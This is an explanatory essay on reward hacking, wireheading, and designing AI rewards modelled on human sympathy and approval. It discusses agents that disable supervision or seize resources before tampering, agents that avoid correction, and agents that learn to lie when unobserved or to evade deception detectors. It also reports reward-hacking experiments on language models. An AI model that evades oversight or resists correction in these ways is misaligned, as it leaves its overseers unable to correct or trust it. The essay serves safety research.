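*When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an AI safety forum, reports that the writer Gwern disagrees and thinks a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do aim at reward. Other critics point to programs such as AlphaZero, which searches through possible moves for the ones most likely to win. They also argue that a simple training method that does no planning can produce a network that makes its own plans, and that these plans may aim at reward.

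The two sides often have different agents in mind. Turner's essay was mainly about simple learners that do not plan, and he accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent that always picks the actions with the highest predicted reward, would wirehead. To see the difference, suppose an agent has read in a manual that tampering pays 10, while its usual work pays 1. The table shows how it would value each option if it predicted the reward signal directly, and if it relied on values learned from experience with a learning rate of 0.2:

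| How the agent judges plans | Work | Tampering, never tried | Tampering, tried once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts the reward signal | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Uses values learned from experience | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The agent that predicts rewards tampers immediately. The one that relies on experience keeps working, but tampering once by accident is enough to make it prefer tampering. So Turner's argument is reassuring only if developers can keep the agent from tampering until it has other values and understands what tampering would do to it. Turner says this himself, and compares preventing early tampering to keeping cocaine out of a baby's crib.

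People seem to be a mixture of the two. We plan, and we sometimes choose things because we expect to enjoy them, but we don't treat every reliable report of pleasure as a reason to act. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx describes a related puzzle. Theorists want reward in humans to be both a simple innate signal that drives learning and what people are ultimately trying to achieve, but it isn't obvious that one thing can be both.

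Language models are harder to classify. In *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner argues that almost all the cheating people have seen in these models gets a high score without tampering with the reward signal. For example, a model might write code that returns the expected answers to particular tests instead of solving the problem. He cites an Anthropic experiment in which researchers tried to lead Claude step by step towards editing its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

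That result is good evidence that the model had no strong urge to tamper in that setting, but it doesn't show what the model was aiming at in the other trials. A comment below Turner's post suggests asking which step in the causal chain leading to reward the AI is motivated by. It might want to solve the problem, pass the test, or have a high number in the computer's memory, and all three could produce the same behaviour until it had a chance to get one without the others. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds another possibility, an AI that wants to be the version its developer deploys and would give up reward to achieve that.

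Turner now thinks language models are more likely to seek reward than he thought in 2022, partly because they learn what reward is before reinforcement learning begins. He still predicts that ordinary training won't make them seek it spontaneously.

### Too much updating or too little

If an agent's values protect it from bad rewards, a developer might want to stop changing those values once they are good enough. Byrnes concludes in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* that stopping replaces one set of problems with another.

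He describes two learning processes in the brain. One learns facts, for example that the capital of Uganda is Kampala. The other changes what a person wants, for example after they try a new activity and enjoy it. A developer can't turn off the first without making the AI useless, but could turn off or limit the second.

If the second process runs for long enough, the agent's desires fit the reward function too closely, and the agent learns to exploit the function's mistakes. Suppose the function rewards positive feedback from people. An agent that has learned exactly what the function rewards may realise that it could force people to give good feedback by kidnapping their families.

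This differs from the failure in Redish's model, where the agent comes to value the drug at more than any reward it delivers. Matching value more closely to reward would help there, but that close match causes the problem in an agent that has learned exactly how much reward its hack produces.

If developers stop the updates early, the agent keeps whatever values it has at that point, which could depend on the order of its training tasks or on the random numbers used to start training. Fear of spiders is a human example of a value that gets stuck. The thought of a spider causes alarm, and the alarm then seems to confirm that spiders are dangerous, even after thousands of encounters with harmless spiders.

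Byrnes considers another problem more serious. The agent's values refer to concepts such as "human flourishing", which won't clearly cover every case the agent meets. He gives the example of persuading an unhappy religious fundamentalist to give up their faith, which might count as helping or manipulating them. A person would think it over and consult their own moral feelings, but an AI whose values no longer respond to any reward has nothing comparable to consult, so it might decide almost at random.

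A reader replied that language models such as Claude already reason sensibly about unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions picked up from human writing. The reader also doubts that innate instincts matter as much as Byrnes thinks, since for most of history people lived alongside slaves without objecting. Byrnes anticipates part of this reply in his post, saying that strange hypothetical cases are not really new to a language model because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. He seems right about many tests, but his argument makes it hard to say what result would change his mind.

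Stopping at the right moment might not solve the problem either, because an agent can learn a bad value before a good one. "Don't get caught misleading people" may be easier to learn than "don't mislead people", because people get annoyed only when they notice they've been misled. Byrnes therefore prefers to block particular updates in particular situations, which he thinks the brain does with some social feelings. He doesn't claim to know how to do this safely in an AI.

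### Why a wireheading AI might not sit still

Byrnes thinks the danger from a wireheading AI comes before it starts wireheading, while it is still deciding how to get there. He sees some truth in the picture of an AI that is already wireheading as a person in the middle of a drug high, useless but harmless.

An agent that considers tampering should expect its developers to notice, shut it down and fix the fault. Suppose honest work pays 0.8 per step, tampering pays 1, and the agent has a discount factor of 0.99. If it tampers openly, there is a 5% chance after each step that people will shut it down for good. Its options are then worth:

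| Plan | Expected discounted reward |
|---|---|
| Work honestly | 80 |
| Tamper immediately | about 17 |
| Spend ten unpaid steps removing the risk, then tamper | about 90 |

Supervision discourages careless tampering but also gives the agent a reason to get rid of the supervision. Byrnes imagines an AI that seizes control of its surroundings or the power grid, or builds a second AI to guard it while it wireheads. The third plan in the table works only if nobody catches the agent during the ten steps. If the chance of getting caught were above about 12%, honest work would again be the better choice.

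The argument applies only to an agent that plans ahead and cares a lot about future reward. Metoyer's agents did neither well, and a penalty for each press was enough to stop them. An agent with only a weak wireheading drive might also refuse to harm anyone to get more reward, but Byrnes warns that such an agent could change itself into one with a strong drive. According to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), once an agent has found an easy way to get high reward, it "won't be inclined to stop".

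### Judging the future by present standards

One remedy is to have the agent judge every plan by the reward function it has now. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. Write *R*(*S*; Θ) for the reward that a function with settings Θ gives to a state *S* of the world. At time *k*, a standard agent tries to maximise

Σ *R*(*S*_t; Θ_t)

where Θ_t stands for whatever the settings will be at each future time *t*. The agent can raise this sum by changing the settings. The modified agent maximises

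Σ *R*(*S*_t; Θ_k)

with the settings fixed at their present values. Making rocks count as diamonds tomorrow does nothing for an agent that judges tomorrow's rocks by today's settings.

But this agent may also resist correction. Everitt and colleagues tested the idea on paper with a grid world in which the reward function initially rewards rocks instead of diamonds by mistake. Walking past the user corrects the function. An agent that foresees how a new function would change its later actions avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. Like the drinker who takes disulfiram, it protects its present values from a later change, but its present values are the mistaken ones.

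Everitt and colleagues propose an agent that plans as if it would always follow its current reward function, even though it won't. This agent has no reason to avoid or seek out the user. It follows its route, accepts the correction and collects diamonds. The drawback is that it won't protect a good reward function from accidental damage.

Koen Holtman's simulations for *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) show the same tendency to resist change. His agent preferred building petrol cars to electric ones. It would create a successor with a slightly higher reward for electric cars, but not one with a reward high enough to make the successor switch to building them.

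Everitt and colleagues also assume that the reward function affects the world only through what the agent does. This assumption can fail, for example when other people can read the function, because an agent might then change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, turned the principle into a working training method. Whenever their agent gets a surprising reward, it asks what learning from the experience would do to it. It trains one temporary copy of itself with the experience and another without it, and predicts how each would behave over the next *n* steps. It then scores both with its present estimates:

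*G* = *R*(*s*₀, *a*₀) + γ*R*(*s*₁, *a*₁) + … + γ^(*n*−1)*R*(*s*_n−1, *a*_n−1) + γ^*n* *Q*(*s*_n, *a*_n)

Here *R* is the agent's learned model of rewards, and *Q* is its learned value for an action in a given situation. The agent keeps the experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well. It's as if someone could take cocaine once, see that remembering it would make them neglect their children, and erase the memory.

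The method worked in four grid worlds and three tasks with simulated robots. One robot arm had a hidden button that gave a bonus of 50, and ordinary agents learned to seek such bonuses. Opryshko and colleagues' agents did about as well at the real tasks as agents trained on the true reward.

For the check to work, the agent has to look far enough ahead. When the researchers compared the agent before and after a single training update, the check didn't reliably prevent hacking. The agent's behaviour changed only after its values had started to shift, and by then it was judging the change by its new values. A person who judges their drug use only by whether it still seems fine today could have the same problem.

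The method also needs the agent to start with good values, because an agent that has already learned to value a hack will approve of experiences that lead to more of it. Without early training on hack-free examples, the method gave no protection, though 300 steps of this training were enough in one grid world. Opryshko and colleagues prove that if the agent's scores are never wrong by more than ε, it will reject any experience that makes true performance worse by more than 2ε, but nobody can guarantee that ε is small. The checks also made training on the robot tasks 1.8 to 4.2 times slower.

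None of this would stop cue-triggered 'wanting' from overriding an agent's present values.

### When the evidence is fake

An agent that leaves its reward function alone can still feed it false information. Byrnes argues in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* that an agent which judges plans by its current values would not want to fool itself. If a supervillain threatened to blow up the moon, someone who loved the moon wouldn't like the idea of tricking themselves into believing that the moon is a paper circle taped to the ceiling. A commenter replied that humans fool themselves all the time, which is true, and a copy of the human system might do the same.

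Daniel Dewey's observation-utility agent, proposed in 2011, uses a fixed function to score the whole predicted history of its actions and observations. If a plan includes taping pictures of diamonds over the camera, that step is part of the history, and the function can give the plan a low score. Byrnes thinks a brain-like AI would resemble this kind of agent, except that experience would keep changing the function.

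The function is hard to write. Everitt and colleagues show that a suitable one exists whenever some fixed way of acting reliably does the task. In their grid world, the function could give reward only if the agent goes up one square, then right, and then stops. But a programmer who knew the correct moves could program them directly.

Hibbard instead proposes rewarding the agent based on what it believes about the world. An agent that has covered its camera with fake diamonds still needs to know where the real ones are to predict what it will see when the fakes come off. The reward function must be able to interpret those beliefs. Everitt and colleagues point out that the same belief, 90% confidence in one state and 10% in another, could be stored as (0.9, 0.1) before an update and (0.1, 0.9) after it. A reward function that still used the old encoding would reward the opposite behaviour.

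Value reinforcement learning tries to avoid having to write down the goal in advance. Everitt and Hutter treat each reward as evidence about an unknown utility function *u*, which says how good each state really is. The agent starts with a probability *C*(*u*) for each candidate and updates it when it sees a reward. An action is worth

*V*(*a*) = Σ *B*(*s* | *a*) *B*(*r* | *s*) *C*(*u* | *s*, *r*) *u*(*s*)

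This isn't enough to prevent tampering, because the agent can manufacture evidence. Suppose the chess agent thinks there is a 2/3 chance that losing is bad (−1) and a 1/3 chance that losing is good (+1). Avoiding a loss is worth 0 either way. If the agent loses on purpose and makes its sensor report a reward of 1, it will treat that reading as evidence that losing is good and calculate that it has achieved a value of 1.

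Everitt and Hutter therefore allow only actions for which

*B*(*r* | *s*) = *C*(*r* | *s*)

for every reward *r* and every state *s* that the action might lead to. In words, the rewards that the agent expects to see must match the rewards it would expect from its honest uncertainty about what is good. After a loss, it should expect a reward of 1 with probability 1/3. With the rigged sensor it expects a 1 for certain, so the rule forbids rigging the sensor. For the actions that remain, the formula simplifies to

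*V*(*a*) = Σ *B*(*s* | *a*) *C*(*u*) *u*(*s*)

and losing is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3. The agent avoids losing, and it can still learn from rewards it hasn't rigged. A sensible person treats pleasure in a similar way when they discount how brilliant an idea seemed while they were drunk.

In a small test with 20 possible states, an ordinary reward-maximiser always chose a state with a rigged sensor, while the constrained agent did not. But the theory covers only one action followed by one reward, and addiction develops over many actions and rewards. The designer must also supply a list of candidate utility functions and reasonable starting probabilities. If every candidate treated a drug's effects as good in themselves, the agent could take the drug without rigging anything.

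## Rewards for sympathy and approval

If an agent protects its values, its safety depends on what those values are. Researchers who want to copy the brain's rewards mainly hope to copy the drives that make people care about each other and about what others think of them. Steven Byrnes has described in some detail how these drives might work. By his account, people exploit both all the time. They look away from suffering that would upset them, and they cheer themselves up by imagining that others admire them.

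### Rewards based on behaviour or on thoughts

Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on what the agent visibly does and what happens in the world. Points in a video game fit this description, as does the score that a second AI model gives a chatbot's answer. Almost all reward functions in AI research are behaviorist. A few also depend on what happens inside the agent. For instance, a curiosity reward function may reward an agent for events that it failed to predict.

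Byrnes thinks human social rewards also depend on thoughts. Someone who hears a confusing remark and realises an hour later that it was a compliment feels pleased at that moment, although nothing outside their head has changed.

*“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025) argues that rewards based only on behaviour teach an agent not to get caught. Suppose an honest answer earns 1, an undetected lie earns 2, and a detected lie earns −5. If people detect 80% of lies and the agent can't tell which, a lie earns 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 5 = −3.6 on average, and the agent learns to be honest. But if it learns to recognise when nobody will check, it can earn 2 by lying then instead of 1 by being honest.

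Byrnes doubts that the agent would settle on the simpler rule "don't lie", because game-playing programs easily learn rules with exceptions, such as avoiding the ghosts in Pac-Man except when they turn blue. Developers could set traps by giving the agent fake chances to misbehave and punishing it for taking them. He thinks this would mainly teach it to recognise traps, just as a prisoner punished for several escape attempts will still leave if a riot opens the gates. The comparison is a little unfair, because the prisoner wanted freedom before the guards punished him, whereas training shapes the AI's goals themselves.

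A commenter raised two better objections. The first is that monitors need only be good enough that the agent can't systematically exploit them. In the example above, honesty remains the better choice whenever the chance of getting caught is above one in seven. The second is that training rewards only results that come within a limited period, so a long campaign for power might never be rewarded. The commenter thought Byrnes should say that scheming might happen, not that these methods are doomed.

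Byrnes toned down a few passages but kept his conclusion. He replied that people make plans that go far beyond anything they have been rewarded for, giving the example of his ten-year-old, who has a 30-year career plan. His claim is also about what the agent would want to do if it were sure of getting away with it, and good monitoring may not change that. He accepts that training with human feedback has not made today's language models want to launch coups, but he thinks this is because that training is weak and the models learn so much from human text.

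### Training on thoughts

Developers could instead reward or punish an AI's thoughts directly, but many safety researchers consider this a terrible idea. Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." If developers punish a network whenever a detector finds deceptive thoughts, the network may become less deceptive, or it may learn to deceive in ways the detector misses.

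Byrnes agrees with this argument but thinks the brain avoids the simplest version of the problem by storing beliefs, which change when predictions fail, separately from desires, which change when rewards arrive. If the thought of a friend in pain brings a punishment, plans that would hurt the friend become less attractive. The punishment doesn't directly change the person's concept of the friend or of pain, so the reward function can still recognise both.

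A week after publishing this, Byrnes added that it was oversimplified. If an agent happens to find a way to deceive people without setting off the alarm, the reward will make it deceive them that way more often. A commenter on his earlier post had similarly worried that an agent could learn to fake the inner signs of sincerity, and Byrnes partly agreed. He doesn't think the brain's version is very robust either.

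Language models do not keep beliefs and desires apart in this way, so engineers would have to separate them. One reader suggested gradient routing, a method that directs particular training updates to particular parts of a network, but it isn't clear that a model has separate parts for desires. The interpretability company Goodfire has the broader aim of using knowledge of a model's internals to steer training as it happens, instead of training the model, testing it and trying again.

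### The spider behind you

A reward based on thoughts can respond to things that nobody can see. *Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) uses the fear of spiders to explain why this matters. An innate circuit can react to a spider in view, but not to one probably behind the sofa, because the only evidence for the second spider is a belief.

Suppose a person receives a reward of −1 when they see a spider and 0 when the spider is hidden. At first they fear both situations equally, valuing each at −1, because the two are similar. But hidden spiders bring no punishment, so with a learning rate of 0.2, the value of a hidden spider rises to −0.8 after one encounter, −0.64 after two, and about −0.11 after ten. The person has learned that hidden spiders are fine and that closing their eyes is a good way to deal with spiders.

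The fear lasts only if the reward function itself responds to the hidden spider, which Byrnes's thought assessors make possible. Each encounter then brings a real punishment of −1, so the fear isn't unlearned.

Compassion would have the same problem if it depended on seeing people, since we would gradually stop caring about anyone who was absent. Byrnes suggests that the brain has a learned detector for other people, which also responds to thoughts of them but updates only when a person is physically present.

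*Reward Function Design* describes a hypothetical offer in which the writer gets a bubble tea for his wife in exchange for destroying a planet of happy aliens. The aliens are too far away for him to ever see, and nobody would find out. He would refuse, because the thought of their suffering is painful in itself. An AI with rewards based only on behaviour would not be punished for accepting.

### A circuit for compassion

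In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024), he proposes a circuit that could produce these rewards. Suppose someone meets a colleague called Zoe:

1. Innate detectors for faces, voices and ways of walking switch on a signal that means "thinking of a person". A learned predictor can also switch it on when Zoe is absent.
2. For a fraction of a second, the signal draws attention away from the person's own bodily feelings. The parts of the cortex that represent feelings now reflect whatever the person associates with Zoe. If she looks stressed, they represent stress.
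3. A predictor that has learned to recognise the person's own pleasure and displeasure responds to this activity. Because the "person" signal is on, the steering subsystem treats the result as Zoe's feeling.
4. A setting that runs from friend to enemy determines the sign of the reward. A friend's pleasure is rewarding, and so is an enemy's pain.
5. A brief rise in arousal makes the reward or punishment larger when the encounter feels important, as it might with a boss.

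As a rough formula,

reward = *a* × *f* × *p*

where *a* is arousal, *f* is positive for friends and negative for enemies, and *p* is how good the other person seems to feel. If *a* = 2, *f* = 1 and a friend is in severe pain, with *p* = −1, the reward is −2.

In Byrnes's terms, this one circuit produces both "sympathy reward", which makes us want our friends to be happy, and "approval reward", which makes us want them to be happy with us. It does so because it responds most strongly to things like eye contact, when the other person is usually thinking about us. If Zoe smiles at that moment, the reward reinforces making her smile at us. With enemies, the circuit makes us enjoy their suffering and want to provoke them.

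### Escaping from sympathy

Helping is one way to end the punishment for a friend's pain, but any change to the numbers in the formula will do:

| Response to a friend in severe pain | Reward |
|---|---|
| Keep watching | 2 × 1 × (−1) = −2 |
| Help until the friend feels all right | 2 × 1 × 0 = 0 |
| Look away and think about something else | 0, because the signal is off |
| Stop seeing the friend as a person | 0, because the signal is off |
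| Decide that the friend isn't important | 0.5 × 1 × (−1) = −0.5 |
| Decide that the friend is really fine | 2 × 1 × 0 = 0 |
| Come to see the friend as an enemy | 2 × (−1) × (−1) = 2 |

Byrnes names all of these escapes and says that sympathy itself motivates people to use them. The escapes are a form of reward hacking, since the person feels better while the friend still suffers. Looking away takes less effort than helping and brings the same relief, so Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever keep paying attention. He suggests that anxiety forces their attention back to the friend, that love and a general interest in people help keep it there, and that people enjoy thinking of themselves as compassionate.

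A 1981 experiment by the psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues suggests that people don't always prefer to escape another person's suffering by looking away. Students watched a woman called Elaine apparently receive electric shocks, and could offer to take her place. If they refused, some would have to keep watching, while others could leave. Among students who believed that Elaine was unlike them, 64% offered to help when they couldn't leave, but only 18% when they could. Most of those who believed she was like them offered to help in either case. Each group had only 11 students, but the difference between 64% and 18% is large.

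*Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (Batson, 2009) defends the view that sympathy makes people want to help others for the others' sake, against the view that all kindness is a way to benefit oneself. Byrnes's theory falls between the two. An internal reward teaches people to care about a friend, but once they care, they want the friend to be well rather than wanting the reward. The experiment doesn't rule out escape as a motive, though, because someone who leaves the room may keep thinking about Elaine, and in Byrnes's theory the thought is enough to hurt.

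*Emotions as constituents, predictors and outcomes of dehumanization*, by Giner-Sorolla, Martínez and colleagues, reviews evidence that hostile emotions can lead people to dehumanise other groups. This fits the idea that seeing someone as an enemy changes how we respond to them, but it isn't evidence for Byrnes's more specific claim that people dehumanise others to escape the discomfort of sympathy.

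Sympathy can also go wrong when it works as designed. It depends on how someone seems to feel, so a skilled actor can exploit it, and people can feel it for a teddy bear. It gives us some reason to slip a happiness drug into an unhappy person's drink, regardless of what they want. Byrnes thinks that most of us don't do this because we also care about approval. An AI with strong sympathy but no concern for approval might be quite dangerous.

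### Approval on demand

*Social drives 2* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that imagining a friend being impressed produces a faint version of the reward for actually impressing one, without the time and effort. For example, someone whose friends like baggy jeans can put some on and enjoy imagining what they would say. Byrnes thinks pride consists largely of such moments, and suspects that some people have 10,000 of them a day, often without noticing. When someone he respects compliments one of his blog posts, he gets an urge to reread it, and he thinks this is because he imagines that person enjoying each paragraph.

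He calls this an "almost-species-wide, nonstop addiction". The figure of 10,000 is a guess, and "addiction" seems too strong for most of what he describes. A pleasant habit is an addiction only if people keep it up despite serious harm or against their own wishes, and this one often helps them.

Someone saving for a car can feel proud of saving today, long before they have the car. Pride can also make people follow norms when nobody is watching. *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (Byrnes, 2025) contrasts this with a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button whenever the robot follows a rule. Byrnes expects the robot to want its owner to notice it following rules, and to be quite willing to deceive.

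But the habit is like wireheading in that the person gets the reward without the event that normally produces it. The mechanism that preserves compassion for absent people might also preserve this shortcut. If the learned detector updates only when someone is physically there, it can't learn from an imagined admirer that the admiration isn't real.

Byrnes also lists ways in which people chase real approval. They flatter, avoid blame, sugar-coat bad news and compete for status in arbitrary games. They drift away from friends who criticise them, and powerful people surround themselves with flunkies. An AI that could create its own admirers could go further. It might get more reward from a thousand programs that praised everything it did than from one honest user, unless its reward function distinguished between them.

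Norm-following may not last either. Byrnes thinks that people who are sure nobody will find out still feel some reluctance to break a norm, because at a gut level they don't fully believe they are safe. He also gives reasons to expect them to break it anyway.

### Spite

Spite is the easiest of these problems to remove in theory. Byrnes suggests keeping the friend-or-enemy setting permanently positive, so that the agent would never enjoy anyone's suffering. He isn't worried that such an agent would fail to stand up to bullies, since it could oppose them out of sympathy for their victims.

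In step 3 of the circuit, the agent recognises other people's feelings with a predictor trained on its own feelings, so an agent that had never felt spite might misread people who feel it. Byrnes therefore thinks that an AI might need a little spite after all, or might need it only during training.

### The evidence from animals

The best evidence for innate social drives comes from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard. Her group found two sets of neurons in the mouse hypothalamus, one active while a mouse is isolated and the other when it rejoins other mice. After isolation, mice seek more contact than usual, much as a hungry animal eats more. The mice needed touch to satisfy the drive. Asterisk also mentions work from David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech on a separate circuit that combines a mouse's internal state with social contact to control mating.

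These findings support the idea that the hypothalamus contains social drives, but they provide little evidence about sympathy or approval. A mouse can want company without caring whether its companions are happy. Byrnes thinks loneliness has a separate circuit from the one he proposes.

Experiments on helping are more relevant. Byrnes cites a 2015 study in which rats chose the arm of a maze that helped another rat, and a 2014 study in which rats freed trapped rats only if they felt friendly towards them. He admits that neither result requires his circuit, since rats may simply find another rat's happy squeak rewarding. He found no clear evidence on whether rats go out of their way to harm rats they hate.

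As far as Byrnes knows, nobody has found the neurons for his friend-or-enemy setting in any species. He says he becomes less confident as the theory goes on, and that the specific social circuits are its most speculative part. Tracing connections from the brain's innate face detector might reveal the "thinking of a person" signal, if it exists.

The theory is still easy to adjust to fit counterexamples. One reader pointed out that people feel compassion for wounded enemy soldiers and envy towards successful friends. Byrnes replied that the friend-or-enemy setting can flip within a second or two as attention shifts, and that envy isn't really a social instinct. The reader found this plausible but couldn't tell whether it all came from one consistent model. The reader also proposed several experiments, such as recording facial muscles while people think about a rival's good and bad sides. Byrnes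 doubted that they would settle much, because he could explain almost any result. He is probably right, but a theory that flexible isn't yet a reliable guide for engineers.

Norms may also have a source other than approval reward. Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes a dedicated psychological system for learning norms, obeying them and punishing people who break them. If humans have such a system, an AI with a copy of approval reward might flatter people without acquiring much respect for their rules. Another reader asked how a desire for approval could have led anyone to punish rule-breakers before such punishment was admired. Byrnes answered that people first got angry with those who made their lives worse, and others then learned to read such anger as a sign of what someone values.

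### Sympathy without approval

If Byrnes is right, sympathy and approval-seeking come from the same circuit, so a faithful copy would produce both. He thinks people differ in which of the two is stronger because different situations trigger the circuit. In someone who barely reacts to people in the distance but reacts strongly to eye contact, the circuit will mostly be active while others are thinking about them, and they will come to care more about approval. Someone who often reacts to people who haven't noticed them will develop more compassion.

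Nearly everyone a chatbot meets is talking to it, so if it had this circuit, its experience would resemble constant eye contact and would favour approval over sympathy. Developers could try to correct this by letting it learn from people who are interacting with each other and don't know it is there.

Designers could also depart from the brain's design and give the AI no reward when the person's feelings are about the AI. The AI would have to recognise such cases reliably, which could be hard because a user's relief at being helped is partly a feeling about the helper. A simpler approach is to connect one agent's needs directly to another's. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, simulated agents helped a partner only when the partner's distress affected their own internal state, and seeing the distress wasn't enough. Agents could also learn to infer a partner's state from its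 displays of emotion, as long as the two had similar bodies. An AI and a person have different bodies, so an AI that learned this way might misjudge what people feel.

Even if sympathy could be cleanly separated from the desire for approval, building an AI with only sympathy might be unwise. In Byrnes's account, the desire for approval helps stop people from looking away from suffering or drugging the unhappy. An AI without it would need another reason to keep paying attention to suffering and to respect what people want.

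Byrnes says that nobody yet knows how to program approval reward into a reinforcement learning agent. Language models, though, already show some of the same behaviour as people who have approval reward, because they imitate them. In the discussion of *6 reasons*, he denied presenting approval reward as definitely a great plan for making AI safe.

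## What choices and dopamine reveal about the brain's objectives

Byrnes starts from drives the brain might contain and works out what behaviour they would produce. Inverse reinforcement learning instead starts from behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. An engineer could use it to copy human motives without understanding the hypothalamus. But people with addictions keep choosing things they don't enjoy or wish they didn't want, so a method that treats choices as evidence of value could copy the addiction too.

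### Working backwards from choices

Researchers usually assume that people tend to pick the better option, and make fewer mistakes when one option is much better than the others. The standard formula for this is the softmax rule, which gives the probability of choosing option *a* as

*P*(*a*) = e^(α*U*(*a*)) / Σ e^(α*U*(*b*))

Here *U*(*a*) is the total reward the person expects from *a*, and the sum covers every available option *b*. The number α measures how consistent the person is. At α = 0 they choose at random, and when α is very large they almost always take the best option. With only two options, the formula can be rearranged to get the difference in value from the choices:

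*U*(drug) − *U*(food) = ln(*P*(drug) / *P*(food)) / α

Suppose someone picks a drug over food 90% of the time, and α is 1. The difference in value between the two is ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9, or about 2.2. If the food is worth 1, the drug is worth about 3.2.

The person might get a pleasure of 3.2 from the drug. Or they might get a pleasure of only 0.8, less than from the food, while a craving multiplies the drug's pull by 4, as in the κ model of 'wanting'. Since 0.8 × 4 is also 3.2, the choices would be the same in both cases.

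A third explanation comes from *Craving money?* (2024), which models gambling. In this model, craving changes the probability of a choice directly and leaves its value alone. If *P* is the probability without craving and *c* is the strength of the craving, from 0 to 1, the new probability is

*c* + (1 − *c*)*P*

Without craving, someone who gets 0.8 from the drug and 1 from the food would choose the drug 45% of the time. With *c* at 0.82, they choose it 90% of the time, as if craving determined the choice on 82% of occasions.

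A naive method would record the drug's value as 3.2 in all three cases. An assistant built to give people what they value would then supply the drug. If developers instead gave an AI this reward function as its own, the AI wouldn't have a craving, because it would actually receive a reward of 3.2 each time. It would pursue the drug without any of the person's reasons for wanting to stop.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

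More observations can't solve this problem in general. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward function *R* and a "planner" *p* that turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the resulting policy, π = *p*(*R*).

For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. Someone who always takes the drug could be:

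- a perfectly rational person who values taking it
- a person who values nothing and takes it automatically
- a perfectly irrational person who hates it and always does the opposite of what they want

Each description predicts the same behaviour in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in all possible circumstances, so further observation adds nothing. If the person stopped choosing the drug when nothing reminded them of it, the observer could still call them rational and say they valued the drug only when reminded of it.

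Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function, but by this measure the absurd explanations are also very simple. One takes a program for the person's behaviour and adds a line that gives a reward of 1 for doing whatever the person would do anyway. Another takes a sensible explanation and reverses both the reward function and the planner's use of it, which adds little more than two minus signs to the program. Scientists therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish what someone wants from its opposite.

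They also argue, plausibly but without proof, that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones. A full account would have to include, for example, how much an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for a box of chocolates, and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine.

People routinely judge what others want, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share "normative assumptions", which we didn't get from observation alone. The woman with the thalamic electrode begged others to limit her access to the stimulator and then demanded it back. Most of us would say the first request expressed what she really wanted, although she made both.

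An AI that lacked such assumptions might misread people or, worse, change them. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that it could use advertising, drugs or even brain surgery to give people desires that are easier to satisfy. If the AI judged success by people's later choices, creating a craving and then feeding it could count as success.

### Modelling the mistakes

One reply is to build known human weaknesses into the planner. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A method that treats mistakes as random would conclude that this person wants to smoke, because random mistakes wouldn't lead to smoking every day.

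Their model allows for hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward *d* days away might count for 1/(1 + *d*) of its value. Someone who discounts this way takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, because the $110 counts as only $55. But they prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because today those count as about $3.44 and $3.23. After 30 days, they will change their mind and take the $100.

Evans and colleagues apply this to people walking through a small town to find lunch. Alice prefers the vegetarian café but doesn't foresee that she will be tempted, so she takes the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Beth has the same preferences but knows she would give in, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Her detour is evidence that she prefers the café, because someone who simply preferred doughnuts would have no reason to make it. Similarly, taking disulfiram before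 a party is evidence that a drinker would prefer to stay sober.

In another example, a person ate doughnuts on two occasions and took the long route to the café on a third. A model without hyperbolic discounting would conclude that they preferred doughnuts. The model of Evans and colleagues gave a 59% probability that they preferred the café, and 27 of 50 human judges (54%) agreed, which is almost an even split. The experiment shows that people don't simply count choices, but not that either the model or the judges were right.

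*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) assumes that knowing exactly how a person is irrational is enough to deduce their preferences from their behaviour. This works for the multiplied craving, because dividing 3.2 by a known gain of 4 gives 0.8. It wouldn't work if craving alone determined every choice, because the choices would contain no information about pleasure.

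In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found that some kinds of irrationality make preferences easier to infer. If the softmax rule is right, we can infer how strongly someone prefers the drug when they choose it 90% of the time, but only that they prefer it if they always choose it.

They also simulated drivers merging into traffic, with four possible sets of preferences. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same whatever their preferences, so their driving revealed almost nothing about those preferences. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake, depending on how much they cared about speed. Watching them gave about as much information as ruling out two of the four sets of preferences.

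These benefits depend on knowing how the person is irrational. When Chan and colleagues treated systematically biased agents as if their errors were random, the inferences could be worse than if they had ignored the behaviour. Identifying the right type of bias was often enough, even without knowing its exact strength, but with drugs the type of bias is in dispute.

All the agents were simulated because nobody knows real people's true reward functions, so nobody could check the answers against them.

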